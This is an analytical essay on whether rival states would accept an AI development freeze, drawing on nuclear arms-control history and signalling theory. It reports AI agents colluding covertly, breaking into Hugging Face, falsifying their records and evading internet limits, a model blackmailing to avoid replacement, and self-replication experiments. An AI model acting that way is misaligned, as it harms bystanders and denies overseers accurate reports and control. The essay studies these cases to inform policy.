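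In return, the nuclear powers promised not to help others get the weapons, and to share peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member also undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article has no deadline, target or penalty. The global stockpile rose from about 38,000 warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 to around 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. A non-nuclear state could call the rise proof of bad faith, and a nuclear power could reply that stocks have since fallen.

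India refused to join. Its best-known defence of this decision is Jaswant Singh's article "Against Nuclear Apartheid", published in Foreign Affairs in 1998, a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, argued that India had gained nothing from its earlier restraint. He asked why India should devalue its own power if the five recognised nuclear powers went on using the weapons as an "international currency of force and power". If the weapons made those countries safer, he saw no reason they should be dangerous in Indian hands.

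Singh's argument is strong against a nuclear power that calls its own weapons necessary and everyone else's reckless. It is weaker as a reply to a citizen of Nepal or Sri Lanka, because a war between India and Pakistan would endanger them whatever the Americans did. The word "apartheid" also suggests that weak countries had no choice, but most joined the treaty voluntarily, though some did so under pressure. South Korea, for example, ratified it in 1975 while the United States was pressing Seoul to drop a weapons programme.

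The treaty has about 190 members. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But membership does not mean that a government approves of how the nuclear powers have behaved. South Africa's apartheid government built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Its democratic successor helped win support for extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and later joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It apparently considered the unequal rule better than no rule, but still wanted to replace it.

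The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely removed a source of pressure on the nuclear powers. China carried out a nuclear test four days later, and France announced the following month that it would resume testing. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, described acrimony at the time between the five nuclear powers and states that doubted their intentions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states had to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

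The Non-Proliferation Treaty's periodic review conferences are a less reliable measure of discontent over Article VI. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document, but the immediate cause in 2015 was a proposed nuclear-free zone in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was Russia's objection to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The loss of binding limits on arsenals is clearer evidence. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, less than three months before the next review conference was due in New York. That left none of the five powers with a legally binding limit on the size of its arsenal.

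Many members would say that the five have not met Nye's condition of relying less on the weapons over time. These members have stayed anyway, because a neighbour's bomb would worry most of them more than whether the United States has 5,000 warheads or 500.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996

In 1996 governments agreed on a text that banned underground tests as well. By then testing was much less dangerous to bystanders, because nobody had tested in the atmosphere since 1980. The ban's main purpose was to slow the arms race and make it harder for new countries to develop advanced weapons. Holding back new countries was a safety measure for much of the world, but it also gave an obvious advantage to the states that had finished testing.

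According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each, while India had carried out only one. A permanent ban would stop everyone at the same time but leave the Americans with data from a thousand explosions and the laboratories and computers to use it. A ban on large training runs would have a similar effect in AI.

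The nuclear powers did give something up when they stopped testing. France and China, the last to stop, showed this by collecting the data they wanted before accepting the limit. France completed a final series in January 1996. China tested on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day, as Hinman (1996) reports in *Call for nuclear test ban treaty*.

India had called for an end to testing since Nehru's time and had co-sponsored the 1993 resolution that led to the negotiations. In Geneva in June 1996, its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign the draft treaty. She objected that it did not commit the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons and let them keep improving those weapons without test explosions. India wanted a timetable for abolition. She also said openly that India could not accept restraints on its capability while countries around it continued their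 weapons programmes and the nuclear powers refused to disarm.

Under the draft, the treaty could come into force only if 44 named countries, including India, ratified it. India regarded this as coercion. After India blocked agreement in Geneva, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. Bhutan and Libya voted with India, while Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign the unequal treaty, "not now, nor later".

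India wanted to preserve its freedom to test and also had a fair complaint about the terms. It had prepared a test in late 1995, before the negotiations ended, and its tests in May 1998, which Pakistan answered within weeks, could suggest that India's talk of disarmament had been a cover. But Ghose had said openly that India wanted to keep the option, so her objection was franker than Molotov's or Zhou's.

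China had called the 1963 test ban a fraud, but it signed the 1996 ban on the first day, immediately after the United States. In the meantime it had carried out 45 tests and become one of the five recognised nuclear powers. It had evidently objected to the earlier monopoly partly because it was excluded from it.

The treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Yet since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested. The states with the most to lose from renewed testing have mostly refrained from it without being bound to, though they distrust each other. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* describes American doubts that China observes a ban on explosions of any size. China says it is keeping to its moratorium.

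### What the cases say about acceptance

| Case | Was the danger shared? | What the leader would give up | Main objector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly: war would harm many countries, but only one had the bomb | All its bombs, at the end of the process | Soviet Union | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes: fallout crossed every border | Tests above ground and under water | China | Fallout fell; Chinese bomb in 1964 |
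| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Largely | Little at once; a promise to negotiate disarmament | India | Nine nuclear states, about 190 members |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Less than in 1963 | Underground tests, after hundreds of them | India | Not in force, but few tests since |

In all four cases, the danger was real to some degree and the terms favoured states that were ahead. In the dispute over the 1963 treaty, China's objection to the nuclear monopoly and the nuclear powers' concern about fallout were both correct. A government deciding whether to sign needed to know how much fallout the ban would prevent and how much it would give up, more than it needed to know which side was more honest.

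The large number of countries that signed the nuclear test bans is weak evidence that a close rival would accept an AI freeze. Most of the 116 countries that signed the partial test ban had no weapons programme, so falling further behind meant little to them. The states that refused were mainly those with a realistic chance of catching up, such as China and France in 1963 and India in 1996. China's position in AI in late 2026 resembles its nuclear position in 1963, except that it is now much closer to the leader. Well over a hundred governments could join an AI freeze without China, whose participation matters most.

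The agreements had value despite the refusals. The partial test ban reduced fallout without China because China tested far less than the three original signatories. A holdout would do more to undermine an AI freeze if a single project could cause the catastrophe.

The critics are also only partly right that the leaders invented these rules to protect themselves. Nehru asked for a test ban and Ireland for a non-proliferation treaty before the leading powers agreed to either. The leaders shaped the details that gave them most of their advantage, such as the exemption for underground tests and the missing deadline in Article VI. A trailing state might therefore do better to propose the first draft of a freeze than to wait for the leader's.

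### Where nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI

Once a country can be sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so China could accept having a few hundred for decades while the United States had thousands. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind in AI. If each gain in capability brings a further gain in power, a frozen gap would be harder to accept than the nuclear one. A shared limit on capability could create a plateau artificially.

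Most countries could also give up nuclear weapons without becoming much poorer. Brazil could still build power stations, hospitals and aircraft without the bomb. AI is useful throughout an economy, so a limit strict enough to prevent a catastrophe might also deny a country such as Kenya better medicine or higher productivity. Kenya might therefore have more reason to hesitate over an AI freeze than it had over the test ban.

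Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, but private companies build most advanced AI, so governments would have to bind them through national law. An AI freeze would also be harder to verify. In 1963, negotiators could ban the nuclear tests they could detect from outside and leave the rest for later. A forbidden training run may look from outside like any other use of a data centre, so an AI freeze would probably need intrusive inspections from the start. The Soviet Union refused such inspections in 1963, and they were among the main obstacles to agreement in 1946.

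In some ways AI is the easier case. The great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed. If the main danger is losing control of an AI system, the leader's own scientists and citizens are exposed to that danger as soon as the system is built. The leader then has a selfish reason to restrain itself, which the United States largely lacked while it alone had the bomb.

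But the leader in AI would find it harder to convince others of the danger. People around the world had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and by the 1950s laboratories in Japan and elsewhere could measure fallout in rain and fish without relying on the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory. Most of what is known about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the company whose agents carried it out and from evaluators to whom that company gave access, so no foreign government could have checked it independently.

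## What evidence of danger a trailing state could check

A trailing state that distrusts the leader has to make its own estimate of the risk in the acceptance threshold. Scientists abroad could once measure the fallout from nuclear tests, but nobody in Beijing or Nairobi can measure how close an American laboratory is to losing control of its AI.

### Why the danger is hard to check

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up, reported in July that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see results that the companies choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A foreign government depends on the same goodwill and cannot fine the company or summon its staff.

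Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. They can send questions to a closed model but cannot examine its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but China's best models are only months behind, so Chinese scientists can look for many of the same faults in those models soon afterwards. Kenyan scientists can look for them only in models that others have released for download.

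Proof that an AI model is dangerous can also alert other states to its capabilities. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone with an old copy of OpenBSD can confirm the flaw without trusting Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used advanced models to look for flaws and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This is unusually good evidence of a dangerous capability, but every government could also see from it that an American company had the means to break into widely used software. When Chen Yixin warned in September about threats to China's infrastructure, he cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology, according to The Korea Times.

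A developer can safely publish a software flaw once someone has repaired it, but evidence that a model could help design a new pathogen would never become safe to publish, because nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability in the same way.

No one can observe a catastrophe in advance, either. Suppose an AI agent causes a disaster once in every million tasks. A laboratory that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing no disaster, but customers who give it 100 million tasks can expect about 100. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, so a clean result is less reassuring. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but can hardly show that it is safe. Researchers have to infer the risk of large failures from small ones, and two governments that agree on every test result could still disagree about that inference.

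### What companies and government testers report

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the company's tests and their results. The company chooses the tests and edits the text, so flattering results are weak evidence and embarrassing ones are stronger.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that, in an invented office scenario, the model often resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, including China's DeepSeek-R1, found the same behaviour in many of them and published the code. A Chinese laboratory could run that code on DeepSeek's model without Anthropic's cooperation. Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived to leave the models few other options. A rival could test that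 objection by changing the scenarios.

OpenAI made a more damaging admission on 26 August 2026, when it published its own findings on the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. A company has little reason to invent a story in which its agents break into another firm, so the basic facts are believable. But because Hugging Face knew about the break-in and could have reported it, OpenAI was mainly deciding how much to admit. Its candour about some facts is therefore poor evidence that it disclosed everything important.

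The UK AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. It has no product to sell, but Beijing would probably regard it as the agency of an American ally. The institute gives away its testing software, which Chinese scientists can use on any model they can download. They could check the institute's low rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability, but not its results for the American models in the same comparison, because that would require the institute's level of access to those models.

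### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most independent account of the attack comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

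A trailing state should look at the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. The team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then had them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, and the scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but a Chinese official has no way to confirm this.

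Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but disclosed other weaknesses. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The team also acknowledged that METR needs good relations with AI companies and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

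A commenter on the forum LessWrong, below a copy of the report titled *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Reproducing the behaviour would be most useful to a rival, because a second team that gets the same result doesn't have to rely on the first team's honesty.

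People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean. One of the investigators, in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A reader suggested that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task. Both could be right, since an agent that will attack a bystander to pass a test is dangerous even if it has no other goal. But neither interpretation gives a government a figure for the risk of catastrophe.

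### What international scientists have agreed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, had Chinese participants at several levels. China and Kenya were among the countries that nominated advisers, while the published list does not name the United States. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. But the UK AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, and the companies that reviewed drafts included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but none from mainland China. The chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had final responsibility for the text. Nominating an adviser therefore does not commit China to the findings.

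The report, written five months before the attack on Hugging Face, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control for good but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. It left open how likely such an escape was, because experts disagree widely. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes its conclusion that gaps in the evidence "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

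The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has two members from China, two from the United States and one from Russia, all serving in a personal capacity. In July they affirmed broad agreement with a text stating that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also wrote that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Their mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so they could not assess what many trailing states fear most, a rival with stronger AI.

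Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said at the launch that scientists cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the warning in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Beijing would find it hard to dismiss the panel as an American instrument, and the panel is probably the best single source for a country such as Kenya. However, it reviews published research and runs no tests of its own. Its account of what Mythos can do draws heavily on Anthropic's publications, so much of its data is not independent even though the panel is.

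Scientists from China and the West have also issued joint statements since 2023 at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and Yao proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or mislead its designers about whether it could do such things. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they warned that a loss of human control could be catastrophic for everyone and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. They signed as individuals, and they did not settle which test results would show that a system had crossed a red line or how soon a system might cross one.

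### What Chinese bodies say and test

Chinese institutions have described the same danger in their own documents. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers of generative AI to watch for systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the committee and the national computer emergency centre released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It warned of AI that could escape human control and threaten human survival, and asked developers to make sure people could intervene and shut a system down.

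Other authorities have since expressed a similar view. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the Standardization Administration of China, working with the Cyberspace Administration, holds in guidelines for Chinese developers that AI development needs monitoring because the technology may go beyond human control. The guidelines are written mostly for domestic use, so they are better evidence of official opinion than a speech to foreign diplomats. They are weaker evidence of the danger itself, since officials may have adopted the concern from Western research.

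Chinese scientists have produced experimental evidence too. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two downloadable models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, software tools for operating a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The models were following an order on a machine that already held their weights, which is far easier than escaping from a guarded data centre. But anyone with enough chips can repeat the experiment, and China does not have to take an American company's word for the result.

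In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a wider set of tests on Chinese and American models. None crossed the laboratory's red lines, though some reasoning models reached its warning zone for deception or self-replication. Those models are now more than a year old. If newer models crossed the red lines in another round of tests, the results would probably persuade Beijing more than any argument from Amodei.

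The evidence differs most in how much of it a rival could reproduce:

| Evidence | Who produced it | What a rival could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | Little, unless the developer publishes its code |
| OpenAI's account of the attack | The developer, at some cost to itself | Almost nothing without OpenAI's help |
| Wijk and colleagues | Outsiders, on OpenAI's terms | Almost nothing without the models and transcripts |
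| UK AI Security Institute tests | The government of an American ally | Tests on downloadable models |
| International reports | Scientists from many countries, including China | The review of published studies, but not companies' private tests |
| Joint scientific statements | Chinese and Western scientists | No new data to repeat |
| Fudan University experiment | Chinese scientists | All of it |

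By this standard, the strongest evidence concerns the weaker models, because those are the ones that outsiders can get.

### Why accepting the danger has not meant accepting a slowdown

Chinese officials' hostility to Amodei's essay may look inconsistent if they think AI could escape human control. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, called the American companies' proposal a response to Chinese competition and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper argued in the same article that China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

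A government can believe that AI might escape control and still expect to prevent it with testing, monitoring and emergency switches, the remedies in China's framework. Such a government accepts the danger but not the claim that measures milder than a freeze will fail. Tests on today's models cannot settle that claim, because it concerns how well safeguards will work on later ones. Chinese officials might also conclude from the attack on Hugging Face that American companies are careless and should be the ones to slow down.

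Evidence of danger can also make second place less attractive. Chen Yixin accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere, and Lizzi Lee told reporters that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Suppose a demonstration of American hacking agents persuades China that a race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 10 percent, while a freeze would leave 5 percent. The lowest value of second place that China should accept then falls from 95 to 84 percent of what racing would bring. If China valued second place at 90 percent, it should now accept the freeze. But if the same demonstration makes American superiority look more threatening and lowers that value to 80 percent, China should still refuse.

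Scientists faced a similar difficulty over fallout from nuclear tests. In 1958 a UN committee that included American and Soviet members published its first assessment of atomic radiation. The members agreed on much of the science, but most declined to adopt a Soviet conclusion that the findings required an immediate end to testing. The partial test ban was signed five years later.

### Tests that both sides could run

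Better evidence would come from tests that Chinese and American scientists designed together and ran on both countries' models. They would first choose the behaviours to look for, write the tasks and decide how many failures would count as alarming. They could leave a sealed copy of these decisions with a third country such as Singapore, so neither side could change them later.

Deciding in advance matters because a laboratory that runs many tests can publish only the frightening ones. Suppose China thinks there is a 20 percent chance that leading models share some dangerous fault. A test detects the fault 80 percent of the time if it exists and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time if it does not. If the two sides agree on one such test and it raises the alarm, China's estimate should rise to

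(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.80.

Now suppose an American company privately runs 20 independent tests of this kind and publishes one alarming result, which could look identical to the result of a single test. If there is no fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If there is a fault, an alarm is almost certain. China's estimate should therefore rise only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.64 × 0.8), or about 28 percent.

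The testers should also know the models only by code names and announce the results before anyone reveals which is which. Otherwise, the government whose models did worse could decide afterwards that the test had been unfair. A model's style might reveal its identity, so software, or people who see only a record of the model's actions, should do the scoring.

Joint tests of hacking or biological skills would show each government what the other's models could do as weapons, so it would be safer to test how models respond to control. Testers could draw on the attack on Hugging Face by giving agents an impossible task inside a sealed network and counting how many cheat, make forbidden contact with other agents or alter their own records. Chinese laboratories could begin with their own models, without American secrets or permission. If those models behaved as OpenAI's did, Beijing would have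 evidence of the danger that it did not have to take on trust.

Downloadable models are the easiest to test first, because both sides can confirm that they are testing the same model. The strongest closed models would have to stay on their owners' servers, where an owner could secretly substitute a better-behaved version, so inspectors would need a way to confirm a model's identity without copying it.

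Rivals have done comparable work before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating a blast's power. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's public models and published the results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. If two American companies could not complete such an agreement, two hostile governments will find it harder. But a government can order a company to take part, and the US-China dialogue already gives officials a place to discuss testing methods.

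Smaller countries could take part too. Kenya, unlike China, belongs to an international network of government AI safety institutes that has run joint tests since 2024. Kenyan scientists could help write the tasks and rerun the tests on downloadable models, which would give their government a source of advice besides Washington and Beijing.

The leader would have to accept a reassuring result as well as an alarming one. If dangerous behaviour proved rare in both countries' models, the case for a freeze would weaken, and an American government that ignored this could hardly expect China to act on the opposite finding. Both governments would learn more from repeating the same tests on each new generation of models than from any single round. If agents on both sides broke the rules more often as they became more capable, despite better safeguards, China would have its own reason to doubt that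 measures milder than a freeze were enough.

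## What restraint by the leader would make the rationale believable

Joint tests could show China whether the danger is real, but not whether the American government wants a freeze because of that danger or to preserve its lead. China has to judge that by what the United States is willing to give up.

### Why cost makes a claim believable

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon asked how a government can show that it means what it says when an insincere government would say the same thing. It can send a costly signal, an act that only a sincere government would find worthwhile. Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands with a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking, perhaps because voters would punish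 it.

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by Andrew Kydd, applies Fearon's idea about threats to reassurance. A state that wants a rival's trust has to accept a loss or risk that would be too great if it were planning to exploit that rival. A very small gesture convinces nobody, because an untrustworthy state would make it too, while a very large one may be too risky even for a trustworthy state.

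Suppose being believed is worth six units to a leader, because it then gets the freeze it wants. An insincere leader loses one unit of advantage for each month it halts its own frontier training. A sincere leader loses the same advantage but also thinks it is making a catastrophe less likely, so it sees each month as a net loss of half a unit. Both would be willing to halt for up to six months, but only the sincere leader would continue beyond that, up to 12 months. A rival would therefore learn very little about the leader's sincerity from a three-month halt but a great deal from an eight-month one.

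How long the leader must halt its own work to be believed depends on the terms of the freeze. If the freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, an insincere leader gains more from being believed, say ten units instead of six. It would then halt for up to ten months to get the freeze, so a sincere leader would have to halt for even longer to show that it is sincere. A leader that asks only for a common ceiling can convince others with a shorter halt, because it has less to gain by deceiving them.

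In practice a trailing state can only guess at these costs, so even a good signal leaves some doubt. The trailing state in the earlier example began with a 20 percent belief that the leader was sincere, and hearing it talk about safety raised that to 22 percent. Suppose the leader instead does something that a sincere leader would do 60 percent of the time and an insincere one only 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

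(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

Out of 100 such leaders, 12 of the 20 sincere ones would act, and so would eight of the 80 insincere ones. If the leader does nothing, an observer's belief that the leader is sincere should fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

That difference can decide whether the trailing state accepts a freeze. Suppose the trailing state would put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 25 percent if it knew the leader was sincere, since the leader knows its own systems best, and at 10 percent if it knew the leader was not. Its estimate is about 13 percent after the talk and 19 percent after the act. If the freeze leaves a 5 percent risk, the trailing state would accept it after the talk only if second place were worth at least 91 percent of what racing would bring without a catastrophe. After the act, that threshold falls to 85 percent. A government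 that valued second place at 88 percent would therefore refuse after the talk but accept after the act.

### Osgood's small steps

A single large concession is risky for the leader. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a series of smaller ones. One side announces a small step that makes it less threatening, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond with a step of its own. It does not wait for a promise in return, and it continues for a while even if the rival does not respond. Each step should be easy for the rival to observe and small enough that the first side can still defend itself. The steps grow if the rival reciprocates, but the first side responds in kind if the rival takes advantage.

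A leader that divides a concession into small steps must still give up as much to convince a rival. In the example above, eight one-month halts sacrifice as much as a single eight-month halt, and they convince a rival only as they add up. But the leader can end the halts after the second month if the rival is using the time to overtake it.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He ended a programme that had begun during the Second World War, limited further research to defence, and had the stockpile destroyed over the next few years.

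The United States gave up little military power with this decision. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be much use in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The decision also suited the United States as the leader. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued for it in Washington, pointed out that the country had no interest in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

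Nixon's step helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American one, and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. They had no way to find out, because defensive research on germs looks much like offensive research. American intelligence may have added to their suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false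 reports of a continuing American programme.

A leader in AI could repeat this failure. If an American laboratory stopped a dangerous line of research and nobody in Beijing could see that it had stopped, the sacrifice would not build trust. Even a visible sacrifice might not have changed Soviet policy, because some officials would have seen it as a chance to get ahead. The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions in 1969 because its nuclear weapons still protected it.

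### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev's restraint was easier to see. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the move propaganda and argued that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests beforehand. Gorbachev had promised to stop only until the end of the year, and an insincere government could easily have done that without giving up much.

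Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests several times, until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In July 1986 he also let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The instruments would have detected an explosion, so Americans no longer had to rely on Gorbachev's word or on distant monitoring stations. In the summer of 1963, by contrast, Khrushchev had withdrawn an offer of just two or three inspections a year.

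The moratorium did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. It had more influence in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to suspend most American tests for a year, though the measure never became law. Kydd gives more weight to Gorbachev's later actions. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. These steps were hard to reverse and gave up forces that Western governments feared, and most of those governments came to believe him.

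Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending that the Soviet economy could not afford, so the cuts were less of a sacrifice than they seemed. They were still good evidence that he was not planning to attack Western Europe, because a leader planning an attack would hardly have withdrawn the tanks he needed.

### What the AI companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the company discovered its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got round a restriction on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training of its most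 capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits.

OpenAI gave up sales by shelving a finished model, so the decision is stronger evidence that it thought the model unsafe to release than a speech would be. But it had other reasons to be careful. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of the AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Another break-in would also have damaged OpenAI's business, whether or not its managers cared about a global catastrophe.

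In August, Anthropic also halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The steps Amodei announced on 30 November went further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and its control over the model's behaviour had not improved enough by then. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

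Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The frontier as a whole has recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so six weeks are worth about 1.6 points. Anthropic was moving faster than that. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company at that pace could lose six weeks in a year and still improve about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on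 superintelligence* (2026).

The 14-day wait is also a light restriction. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Under the rule, its researchers would have had to wait two weeks before using each model to improve the next, but could have kept working with the previous one.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. The best evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The same post describes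 a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote later that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

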